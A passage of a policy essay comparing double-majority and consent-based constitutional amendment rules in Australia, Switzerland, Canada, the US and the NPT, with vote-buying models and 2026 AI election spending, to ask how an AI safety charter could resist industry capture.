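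Kildea counts the double majority among the reasons federal proposals fail, alongside the choice of issues, party conflict and the higher profile of the national constitution. The rule might also have indirect effects that a recount would miss. An opposition party has more reason to fight a proposal if winning three states is enough to defeat it, and a government has less reason to propose a modest reform if it expects to lose. These effects can't be isolated in the study because federal and state referendums differ in so many other ways.

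A high success rate is not always a good sign either. Electoral officials in New South Wales found in 1995 that many voters didn't know that two constitutional questions were on the ballot. Both passed easily. Kildea thinks that poorly informed voters followed the parties and voted yes, contrary to the usual advice, "Don't know? Vote No". A company that persuaded both main parties to weaken an AI rule might easily win a little-noticed referendum that required only one majority. A double majority would protect the rule only moderately better, judging by Australia's federal referendums, in which eight of the 11 proposals that both sides supported passed.

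The 1933 referendum in New South Wales is the best example of a vote where a second majority might have stopped the change. The conservative government wanted to replace the upper house's appointed members with members elected indirectly for 12 years. Labor said the real aim was to lock it out of power there. Business groups supported the government, which distributed 100,000 copies of a Yes pamphlet. The change passed with 51.5 per cent of the vote, and Labor didn't win a majority in the upper house for another 16 years. The government also had a respectable reason, to stop future governments from filling the chamber with loyal appointees. But if Labor was right about the motive, a single majority let the government change the rules for its own benefit.

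### How often Swiss cantons overrule the voters

Switzerland has used the same kind of double majority for much longer than Australia, with very different results. It has 23 cantonal votes, because 20 cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes.

By the end of 2020, the cantons had defeated ten proposals that most voters supported. These were on weights and measures (1866), protection for tenants and consumers (1955), federal finances (1970), education (1973), economic policy (1975), energy (1983), culture and easier citizenship (both 1994), family policy (2013) and responsible business (2020). Well over 150 amendments have won both majorities. The cantons have therefore overruled at most about 6 per cent of popular majorities, while the Australian states have overruled five of 13,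 or 38 per cent.

Swiss voters approve about three-quarters of the amendments that their parliament proposes, which is close to the success rate of Australian state referendums. A double majority is therefore compatible with frequent change. Voters approve only about a tenth of the amendments that citizens propose by collecting signatures, which the government and most parties usually oppose. Kildea found the same connection with party support in Australia. Switzerland also has more cantons than Australia has states, which makes ties and chance differences less important, and its voters decide on national questions several times a year, so an amendment is a more ordinary event there.

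Swiss proposals have sometimes won a majority of cantons but lost the national vote. In 2002, a proposal to restrict asylum won 12.5 cantonal votes but only 49.9 per cent of the popular vote. This has never happened in Australia.

Several changes that the cantons blocked later passed in a revised form. The delay was three years for economic policy, seven for energy, 23 for easier citizenship and 33 for education. The citizenship proposal that passed in 2017 was narrower than the 1994 one and applied only to the third generation of immigrant families. Such a delay can produce a more widely acceptable text. But even three years would be long for an AI safety rule, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

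### The responsible business initiative of 2020

The Swiss case most relevant to AI is the responsible business initiative, because it would have imposed new duties on powerful companies. A coalition of charities and campaign groups proposed it. Companies based in Switzerland would have had to check that their activities abroad respected human rights and environmental standards. People harmed by a foreign company under Swiss control could have sued the Swiss parent, which would have had to pay unless it proved it had taken proper care.

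The government, the majority in parliament and the main business associations opposed the initiative. In November 2020 it won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote but only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. The three most populous cantons, Zurich, Bern and Vaud, voted in favour. Parliament had prepared a weaker law in case the initiative failed, and that law then took effect. It requires large companies to publish reports and some companies to check their supply chains for child labour and for minerals that finance conflict.

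The Greens later suggested that blocking a popular majority should require two-thirds of the cantons. The initiative would have passed under that rule, because the cantons against it had 14.5 votes, or 63 per cent. Whether an initiative that most voters supported became law therefore depended on which of two reasonable versions of the double majority applied.

Opponents of the new business rules narrowly lost the popular vote but won on the cantonal count. This shows that a double majority can protect companies from a rule that the public wants. If the duties had already been in the constitution, the companies would have needed both majorities to remove them. The result doesn't prove capture, because voters in the smaller cantons may have had good reasons to vote No, such as doubts about Swiss courts judging events abroad. The government shared some of those doubts.

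In January 2025 the campaigners launched a second initiative on the same subject and collected the necessary signatures within weeks.

### The dispute over the European Union treaties

A constitutional amendment in Switzerland always needs both majorities, but an international treaty often needs only the voters' approval. In 2026 this difference became the subject of a major political dispute. The government had signed a new package of treaties with the European Union in March (Journal21, *Ständeräte untergraben das Paket Schweiz-EU*, 2026), and a popular vote was to follow.

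The government wanted a simple majority to decide the vote. It argued that the constitution provided for this, according to Südostschweiz's *Bundesrat will weiterhin kein Ständemehr für EU-Verträge* (2026). A committee of the Senate, the chamber that represents the cantons, proposed attaching a constitutional amendment to the package, so that the amendment would need the cantons' approval too. Another proposal was to require both majorities without amending the constitution. The government replied that the legal conditions for this did not exist, but parliament has the last word.

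The Swiss Senate voted to require approval from both voters and cantons for the EU package, Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (2026) reported on 1 October. The package then went to the other chamber, where two committees disagreed in November. One wanted both majorities for the central part of the package, according to Meier's *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III* (2026). The committee in charge of the package opposed requiring a cantonal majority, according to *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* (2026).

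Each side had a precedent. In 1992 parliament put membership of the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single market to other countries, to a vote requiring majorities of both the people and the cantons, and it won neither. Later packages of treaties with the EU needed only a popular majority and passed. Politicians arguing about the correct procedure can also guess which one helps their side, since smaller rural cantons tend to be more sceptical of the EU than the cities.

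The same argument would arise under an AI charter that required a double majority for "fundamental" changes without defining the term. A company that wanted weaker safety tests would call a change technical if it relaxed a test and fundamental if it made one stricter. Whoever decided which label applied would in effect choose the voting threshold, and could do so after seeing how the vote was likely to go.

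## When the units most affected must consent

Some changes to the Australian Constitution need the approval of a particular state as well as both majorities. Section 128 also requires a majority of the votes in a state for any change that would cut that state's share of the seats in either federal chamber, cut its minimum number of seats in the House of Representatives, or move its borders. This is affected-unit consent, meaning that a unit must approve a change that singles it out. Quick and Garran called this a "three-fold assent", from the nation's voters, voters in most states, and voters in each state affected.

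The protection matters most to small states. Every state has the same number of senators, and each original state has at least five members in the House, although Tasmania's population would entitle it to fewer. If a government proposed to allocate Senate seats by population, Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania would all lose seats, and any one of them could veto the plan. A veto in Tasmania would take at most 207,162 No votes, or 1.1 per cent of the national electorate.

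Australia's federal Parliament can also change a state's borders without a national vote if that state's parliament and a majority of its voters agree. Wikipedia's *Section 123 of the Constitution of Australia* quotes the provision.

A state can't veto a change merely because the change hurts it. Quick and Garran observed that nearly every new power for the federal government takes something away from the states. If every state that a change "affected" had a veto, almost every amendment would need the consent of all six states.

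### The disputed closing words

The list of protected interests ends with a phrase that may extend it. In the Parliamentary Education Office's published text, a state must also approve a change "in any manner affecting the provisions of the Constitution in relation thereto". Quick and Garran took "thereto" to cover all the matters listed before it (seats, minimum seats and borders). On that reading, a state might have to approve a change to the rules on representation even if it lost no seats. On a narrower reading, "thereto" refers only to the state's borders, the last item listed.

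The drafting history gives the narrower reading some support. The 1891 and 1897 drafts that Quick and Garran reproduce protect seats but don't contain the phrase. The main later change they record to this paragraph is the protection for borders, which the colonies' premiers added in 1899. If the phrase was added at the same time, the premiers may have meant it only for borders. But Quick had been a delegate to the convention of 1897–98 and Garran the secretary of its drafting committee, so they were well placed to know. Crennan's list of the changes that need what she calls a triple majority omits the closing words.

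The question arose in Australia's 1967 referendum. Section 24 of the Constitution requires the House to have about twice as many members as the Senate, and the government wanted to remove this requirement so that the House could grow on its own. No state would have lost a senator, but section 24 also guarantees each original state at least five House seats, so changing it could count as "affecting the provisions" on representation. Strangman, in *The Defeated 1967 Nexus Referendum*, describes the campaign from inside the office of Vince Gair, a senator who led the opposition. In December 1965 Gair announced that a parliamentary committee had obtained legal opinions, never published, that every state would have to approve the change. Strangman thinks Gair was preparing an argument for use if the referendum passed. It failed, with 59.75 per cent of voters saying No and only New South Wales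 voting Yes.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a state's voters would have to approve its abolition, as they must approve even the smallest change to its border. Craven (1989), in *Would the Abolition of the States be an Alteration of the Constitution*, notes that from 1918 to 1971 the Labor Party's platform called for abolishing the states. Craven found nothing in the convention debates to suggest that the consent paragraph was intended to guarantee the states' continued existence rather than protect certain of their interests. The delegates took their existence for granted. Whoever drafts a list of protected interests can easily leave out the most important one because nobody imagines it is at risk.

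Quick and Garran also noticed that the paragraph protects a state's seats but not the requirement for a majority of states, so an ordinary double majority could abolish that requirement.

### A clause that has never decided a result

The consent clause has never been the only obstacle to a change. Every failed proposal fell short on the ordinary state count, according to The Tally Room. Of the eight that passed, only the 1910 proposal on state debts lost in any state, and it did not concern seats or borders.

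The clause may have discouraged governments from proposing some changes. But a plan to take senators away from small states would probably lose in those states anyway, so it is hard to say how much it adds.

Quick and Garran report a strong objection to vetoes of this kind from John Burgess, an American political scientist. Burgess accepted that equal representation of states in the US Senate might be good policy, but he called the rule that shields it from amendment "a relic of confederation" and thought that putting anything beyond the normal amending power invited revolution. Quick and Garran were less worried, partly because the British Parliament could still step in if a state blocked an urgent reform. As Crennan explains, the Australia Acts of 1986 ended that possibility. An AI charter between sovereign countries would also have no higher authority to break a deadlock, so its members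 could escape a veto only by persuading the country that held it or by leaving to write a new charter.

### Vetoes in America, Canada and the nuclear treaty

| Rule | Changes it covers | Who must consent | Other approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, section 128 | Cuts to a state's seats or changes to its borders | Voters in that state | National majority and four of six states |
| United States, Article V | Loss of a state's equal vote in the Senate | That state | Usually two-thirds of each house of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
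| Canada, section 43 | Provisions that apply to some provinces but not all | Legislature of each of those provinces | Federal Parliament |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VIII | Every amendment | Every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and some other parties | Majority of all parties |

The American proviso (GPO, *Mode of Amendment*, 2017) protects a single interest. It doesn't expressly protect itself, so lawyers have long debated whether one amendment could delete it and a second could then cut a state's senators. If Australia's closing words are read broadly, they probably prevent this, because the consent paragraph is also a provision about seats.

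Article V also shielded two other clauses from any amendment until 1808. One of them stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. The people harmed by the trade had no say, and the restriction on amendments protected the states that wanted the trade to continue.

Under section 43 of Canada's Constitution Act 1982, the affected province's consent replaces the general formula of seven provinces with half the population. The province can veto changes to its own arrangements, but it and the federal Parliament can also make those changes without anyone else's consent. In 2022 Saskatchewan and Parliament used the section to repeal the Canadian Pacific Railway's constitutional exemption from certain taxes in the province, and the company had no vote. In 1998 Newfoundland used it to end the constitutional right of several churches to run publicly funded schools, and the religious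 minorities who objected had no separate veto. How well such a rule protects the people a change affects therefore depends largely on whether the consenting unit shares their interests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives particular members a veto over any amendment, whatever its subject. A majority of the parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the amendment circulates. Only five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) qualify as nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty limits the term to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An approved amendment takes effect only when a majority of the parties, including all the veto-holders, have ratified it. The parties have never amended the treaty, which came into force in 1970. This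 system avoids arguments about who is affected, but it lets the countries with the most weapons block any new limit on themselves.

### Who is specially affected by an AI rule

An AI charter could give a veto to any member that a change would "specially affect". Suppose the change tightens the limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model. The country that hosts the laboratories and data centres could lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage. The countries that supply chips would sell fewer, and several could claim a veto on that ground, since Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Netherlands. The people the limit is meant to protect could live anywhere.

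The word "specially" puts those people at a disadvantage. The cost of a tighter limit falls on a few places and is recorded in company accounts. The benefit is a lower chance of an accident or attack that could hit any member, so hardly any member can show that it benefits more than the rest. A country with badly defended hospitals or power grids might try to show this, but it would have to predict a harm that hadn't yet happened. The standard would usually give a veto to the country whose industry the rule restrains. If the proposal were to loosen the limit, that country would consent, and no other country could easily prove that it faced a special share of the risk.

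International lawyers have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on whether using them was legal. One issue was how much weight to give the practice of the nuclear powers. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, in a dissent, thought that owning the weapon did not make a state specially affected. He looked instead at the consequences of using it, and a weapon that could destroy every state affected them all equally. The same reasoning would apply to the most dangerous AI systems, but a charter that adopted it would have to give a veto to everyone or to no one.

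Drafters would also have to choose the date that determines which countries hold a veto. The nuclear treaty's fixed date preserves the position of the countries that were ahead in 1967. If an AI charter instead based vetoes on where data centres were when someone proposed a change, companies could create a new veto by building in a friendly country.

### A charter with ten members

A hypothetical charter has ten members of equal population, one of which hosts 60 per cent of the computing power. A proposal would halve the amount of computing that developers may use to train a model without a licence. At first, 54 per cent of voters in the host and 60 per cent in each of the other nine members support it, so overall support is 59.4 per cent.

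AI companies then campaign in the host, warn that data centres will close, and persuade 5 per cent of voters there to change sides. Support falls to 49 per cent in the host and 58.9 per cent overall. The proposal still easily wins a double majority, since nine members support it and it needs only six. But if the host has a veto, the proposal fails because one in every 200 of the charter's voters changed sides.

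Without the veto, opponents would have to keep the proposal from passing in more than five members. The smallest successful campaign would cut support to 50 per cent in the host and four other members, which means changing the minds of 4.4 per cent of all voters. With the veto, opponents would need to change the minds of only 0.4 per cent. That makes the campaign about eleven times smaller and lets the companies run all of it in the host, where they already have the most employees and political contacts.

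The host could still make a reasonable case for its veto. It would bear most of the burden, and the other nine could outvote it every time. They might also have motives unrelated to safety. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could slow down the chips or models that one country mainly uses, or try to make a leading country share its technology. Quick and Garran compared a constitution to a deed containing promises between a community and its members. A host that joined because of such promises could fairly object if the others rewrote them.

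But bearing the burden of a safety rule doesn't normally earn anyone a veto over it. A town with a chemical plant can't veto a national pollution law, even if the town loses jobs as a result. The more persuasive argument for a veto is that the host may refuse to join without one. The charter would then cover only 40 per cent of the computing power, and moderate rules for all of it might protect people better than strict rules for less than half.

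However, the host is also the member most open to pressure from the industry, because AI companies pay taxes there and can threaten to leave. If consent comes from the host's government, the companies may need to persuade only a few ministers. Voters may be less sympathetic, since people who live near data centres also put up with the noise and may pay more for electricity. A charter that needs a host veto would therefore do better to require the consent of the host's voters, as Australia does. It could also end the veto after a few years. Article V's temporary shield also expired, but only after about two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

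### Naming the members that hold a veto

Aarne and Petrie's scheme for AI chips names in advance the approvers who must all sign any new rule, which avoids the question of who is affected. The main alternative they consider is a vote in which a new rule needs *k* of *n* votes, and some members may have more votes than others. A member can block a rule alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) If a rule needs seven of ten votes, for example, a member needs four votes to block it alone.

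If each of the ten members had one vote, the tighter training limit would pass nine to one. The host could stop it if the host were an approver, or if votes followed computing power, which would give the host six of the ten votes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own, which would let the industry help decide the rules that restrain it.

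Major states will probably insist on a veto, but supermajority voting has the advantage of letting the other members restrain a state that has become too powerful. States might accept this if they didn't know which of them would become that powerful. Once one country hosts most of the computing power, they will largely know, so members would find it easier to agree on a voting rule before then.

The chip scheme also changes the effect of a veto. Under section 128, a failed proposal leaves the old text in force indefinitely, but each set of chip rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews or replaces it. When the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones. Suppose all ten members were approvers and the host refused to sign the tighter limit. The other nine could refuse to extend the old one, and the host would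 lose more computing power than the rest combined. That would give the host a strong reason to compromise, although the other nine would also be shutting down their own chips.

Approvers could also misuse this power. Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three approvers, two could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third. Letting any single approver extend the old rules would remove that threat, but an approver could then sign stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres.

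### Naming the interests that a veto protects

A charter could list the interests that trigger a veto instead of setting a general test of who is affected. The German imperial constitution, which Quick and Garran quote, required a state's consent for changes to certain rights the constitution guaranteed to that state. An AI charter's short list might cover a member's number of votes, its seat on the governing body, the ownership of facilities on its territory, and rules that restrict it by name. The table compares this list with a general standard in the ten-member example.

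| Proposal | Host's veto under "specially affected" | Host's veto under the closed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the training limit for every member | Yes | No |
| Reduce the host's number of votes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban new data centres in the host by name | Yes | Yes |
| Ban new data centres in any member with over half the computing power | Yes | No |

The closed list gives sensible results for the first three proposals. The fourth falls outside it because the ban uses general words that describe only the host. Drafters could extend the list to any rule that in practice restricts only one member. But if all the leading laboratories were in the host, a limit on the most powerful models would also restrict only one member, and the host would regain its veto over the most important safety rules. Aarne and Petrie, who consider building limits on future rules into the chips, also find it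 hard to write a precise rule against disadvantaging particular states.

Letting a court or arbitration panel strike down disguised attacks on one member would probably be better than a broad veto. The panel might get some cases wrong, and companies would try to influence it, but each mistake would affect only one rule, while the veto could block any attempt to tighten the limits. If a host still refused to join with only this protection, the members could bargain over adding a specific interest to the list. They should not end the list with a phrase like "in any manner affecting", which would give the host an argument for vetoing any tighter limit.

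## What capture is and why blocking can be cheaper than changing

A veto for the host country would make it easier for AI companies to block a tighter safety rule, and any extra condition on amendments has some of the same effect. A double majority makes every rule harder to change, so it protects weak rules that a company wants to keep as well as sound rules that it wants to weaken.

### What counts as capture

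The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it and benefits from it. In his account, established firms often want strict rules, such as licences, because these keep competitors out. Later definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. That would include a safety charity persuading a minister by letter, so it is too broad for judging an amendment rule.

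*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues uses a narrower definition. Capture occurs only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture has to explain what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

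Suppose a company asks a regulator to raise the amount of computing power above which a model needs a safety test. If the company correctly argues that the old limit mostly applies to harmless models, that is ordinary lobbying, and the public may gain from it. If the company hides results showing that some of those models are dangerous, and the regulator raises the limit as a result, that is capture. But experts will often disagree about how dangerous the models are. Then nobody can show what the public interest required, and an accusation of capture may just be a way of attacking the other side.

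Such disagreement is common in AI policy. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Capture can happen without corruption, and it can come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, health care and education among the many interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway a regulator. For example, a profession could support a "safety" rule that mainly protects its members' fees.

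### How companies try to influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts and asked them which channels of industry influence mattered most. The experts were mostly Americans from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) | 15 |
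| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what Stigler feared. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

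These results are nearly three years old, and at the time no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The counts also measure what experts considered important, not what worked. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because companies do most of their lobbying in private.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied one public channel of influence, using 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to American federal agencies about 40 possible AI rules and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This doesn't fit the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran and colleagues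 conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture.

That is mildly reassuring, but the study measured what commenters cited, not whether it changed the final rules. It also couldn't cover private meetings, which the 2024 interviewees considered much more important.

Most of these channels operate before anyone votes. A company can block a tighter limit by persuading ministers not to propose it, but to weaken an existing limit by amendment, it would have to win both majorities.

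### The price of changing a rule

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) introduces a model of how much it would cost to buy a vote in a legislature. Two lobbies bid for legislators' votes. One makes its offers first, and the other sees those offers and gets a last chance to outbid them.

*Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) works through a case with three legislators. Suppose a lobby that wants to change the law makes its offers first, and a lobby defending the law can then spend up to $100 million. The legislators care only about money and vote for the change if the two offers are equal. Two "No" votes defeat the bill, so the defender will try to buy the two cheapest votes.

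Buying more votes than the rules require can be cheaper than buying a bare majority. If the changer buys only the two votes it needs, the defender can get the third legislator for almost nothing and has to outbid the changer for only one of the other two. To prevent that, the changer must pay each of its two legislators $100 million, or $200 million in total. If it instead pays all three legislators $50 million each, any pair costs the defender at least $100 million, and the changer spends only $150 million.

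The changer therefore needs 1.5 times the defender's budget. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, extended this kind of model to legislatures with several chambers and vetoes. They call this multiple the hurdle factor. It is *n*/*q* in a single chamber of *n* members where *q* of them can block a bill, which here gives 3/2.

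If a bill must pass two chambers, the defender can concentrate on whichever is cheaper to block. The changer therefore has to secure both, and the total hurdle factor is the sum of the two chambers' factors. The table applies this to chambers of three members.

| What the change needs | Changer's cost against a $100m defender | Defender's cost to stop a $300m changer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority in one chamber | $150m | Just over $200m |
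| Majorities in two chambers | $300m | Just over $100m |
| Majorities in three chambers | $450m | About $67m |
| Unanimity in one chamber | $300m | Just over $100m |

Each added chamber makes it more expensive to change the law and cheaper to defend it. Whether that helps the public depends on who is defending the law. Suppose an AI company has $250 million to spend on weakening a sound safety rule, and safety groups have $100 million to defend it. The company needs $150 million to succeed with one chamber, which it can afford, but $300 million with two, which it can't. The second chamber also doesn't hurt the safety groups' chances of getting a stricter rule, because they couldn't outbid the company even in one chamber.

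If the budgets were swapped, perhaps because an accident led more people to donate to the safety groups, those groups would have $250 million against the company's $100 million. They could then afford to tighten a weak rule if the change needed one chamber's approval, but not if it needed two. The company couldn't afford to weaken the rule in either case, so the second chamber would only protect the company. A double majority therefore protects whatever rule is in force, as Przeworski objected, and it does the most good when the starting rule is sound and the industry has much more money than its opponents.

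The industry has often had that advantage. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

### How far the model applies to referendums

The defender's advantage comes partly from moving last, and it may disappear if both sides can keep raising their offers. Le Breton and Zaporozhets describe another model of this kind, with one chamber and simple majority voting. In that model, the lobby with the larger budget wins, after an adjustment for the legislators' own preferences.

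But the order of moves explains only part of the asymmetry. A changer who bids first needs 1.5 times the defender's budget with one three-member chamber and three times with two, because it must win both. A defender who bids first needs 1.5 times the changer's budget in either case, because holding one chamber is enough to block the change.

The more important difference is that lobbies in the model can see how each legislator votes and pay accordingly, while voters in a referendum cast secret ballots and companies have to persuade them through campaigns. A second count of the same ballots also probably adds less to the changer's costs than a second chamber would. Defenders still have an advantage because they can concentrate their campaigns on the three states that are easiest to win, where in theory fewer than one in ten of the country's voters could block a change. The model fits better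 if delegates cast the votes, as they would under a treaty, since companies can approach a few delegates individually.

Facchini and Testa (2009), in *Reforming Legislatures*, argue that a second chamber can make capture easier. In their model, a lobby bargains with legislators over an overpriced public project, and voters can punish the legislators at the next election. A legislator gets a better deal by threatening to reject the lobby's offer and wait for another. If the bill has to pass two chambers before a deadline, there may be no time to carry out the threat, and the lobby gets its way with a smaller offer. Facchini and Testa connect this with American state budgets, which legislators often fill with favours for well-connected groups as a government shutdown approaches.

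In their model, a second chamber can make legislators more accountable to voters when time isn't short. Nebraska's experience at least suggests that a single chamber needn't be a disaster. The state chose to abolish its second chamber in 1934, and more recent data place it among the least corrupt American states, despite fears that it would become a "lobbyist's paradise".

The deadline problem could arise in an AI charter whose rules expire unless members renew them, as in Aarne and Petrie's chip scheme. If renewal needed two separate approvals, a company could wait until the last week and offer its support in return for an exemption. An expiry date stops an old rule from lasting indefinitely, but it works better if members can renew the rule quickly.

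### Proposition 22 and rules that start out captured

The argument for a double majority depends on the safety rules being sound when adopted, but companies have good reason to concentrate on shaping the first version. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act while lawmakers were still writing it, by pushing for a wider exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for defining advanced models. Others worry about excessive rules. R Street, an American free-market think tank, argues that campaigners' sincere concerns can give established companies an opening to shape rules that raise their rivals' costs.

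California's Proposition 22 shows how an industry can write a law and protect it from amendment at the same time. In 2019 the state legislature made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack many of an employee's rights. In October 2020 a court ruled against Uber and Lyft under the new law. The following month Californians passed Proposition 22 with 58.6 per cent of the vote, making app-based drivers contractors if the companies met certain conditions. Gig companies spent $224 million on the measure, according to a CalMatters headline in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*.

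The California Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Castellanos v. State of California* (Liu, 2024) sets out Proposition 22's amendment clause. The legislature can amend the law only if seven-eighths of the members of each house agree and the change furthers the law's purpose. Under the clause, no change to the section classifying drivers as contractors counts as furthering that purpose, so even a unanimous legislature can't amend this section, the law's most important, without going back to the voters.

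California's constitution already prevents the legislature from amending a law that voters proposed and passed, unless the voters approve or the law itself allows it. Proposition 22's seven-eighths clause therefore gave the legislature a power it would otherwise have lacked, though one it could hardly ever use. Eleven of the 80 members of the Assembly can block an amendment, and so can six of the 40 senators. In the vote-buying model, leaving out the governor, a lobby seeking to change the law would need about 14 times the defender's budget, compared with four times if ordinary majorities in both houses were enough.

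Two other clauses would have extended the threshold to new laws on related subjects by defining those laws in advance as amendments. California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024) explains that a state appeal court struck down both clauses in 2023 because it found that the definition violated the separation of powers. The court left the rest of the law in force, reversing a trial judge who had struck down all of it.

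The state supreme court then considered the narrower question of whether voters could use an ordinary law to remove drivers from workers' compensation, the insurance system for injuries at work. A group of drivers and a union argued that they couldn't, because California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary" power over that system. The court disagreed, because voters share the power to make such laws. It did not decide whether the amendment clause could stop the legislature from bringing drivers back into the system. According to SCOCAblog's *Castellanos is about framing*, it also left open whether a new law that did so without rewriting Proposition 22 would count as an amendment and need a seven-eighths vote.

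It is harder to say whether Proposition 22 was capture. The companies clearly intended the result and probably caused it. But the law also gave drivers guaranteed minimum pay, health care subsidies and accident insurance, and its supporters argued that drivers wanted to choose their own hours. A clear majority of voters approved it after a very expensive campaign. People who think drivers should be employees will call it capture, while those who value flexible work may call it a good law that also benefited Uber.

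A double majority probably wouldn't have stopped Proposition 22. In the earlier model, which divides the state into six equal regions, a proposal with 58.6 per cent support carries at least four of them about 96 per cent of the time, even with a standard deviation of 8 points between regions. The same rule would then have made the law harder for later voters to repeal. An AI company with a popular first draft could benefit similarly, especially if the draft combined weak safety duties with attractive benefits. Proposition 22 also ties drivers' benefits to the section on their status, because if a court strikes down any part of that section, the whole law falls.

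### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The American elections of 2026 offer some evidence on how easily AI companies and their backers can buy a single majority. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its donors include the president of OpenAI and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

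*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support.

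Bores lost, although the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. This seems to fit the model's prediction that blocking is cheaper, but the race had several candidates, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have defeated a politician it disliked without gaining a vote for lighter regulation.

Stan reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the whole campaign. They became more cautious before the November general election. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The competitive race they spent the most on that month was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate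 candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a lower figure for the AI money supporting Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

Both sides lost races. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout through a Republican primary. She lost in November after the Guardrails Alliance, which supports stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. In Alabama, Public First, which also supports stronger rules, spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign, and he lost in November too. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a sitting Republican and the Democrat Manny Rutinel won.

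These results suggest that tens of millions of dollars can't reliably buy a majority when voters are paying attention and the other side is spending too. But they are weak evidence about how much the money mattered. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, and many might have lost without the money too. Overall success rates don't help much either, because a super PAC can improve its record by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out about the cryptocurrency industry.

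Money can also deter legislation in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to propose an AI safety law at all. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to make that threat again.

We can't tell from these elections whether companies could win two majorities, because each race had a single count. Voters were also choosing people, and a candidate's position on AI was only one reason to vote for them. The closest thing to an amendment vote was the 41 local and state ballot measures on AI data centres held on the day of the general election, and voters rejected the data centres in 40 of them.

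If people felt the same way about AI safety rules, companies would struggle to win even a national majority for weakening one. A second count would then add little protection and would mainly affect proposals to make the rules stricter.

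## Ways to get round an amendment rule

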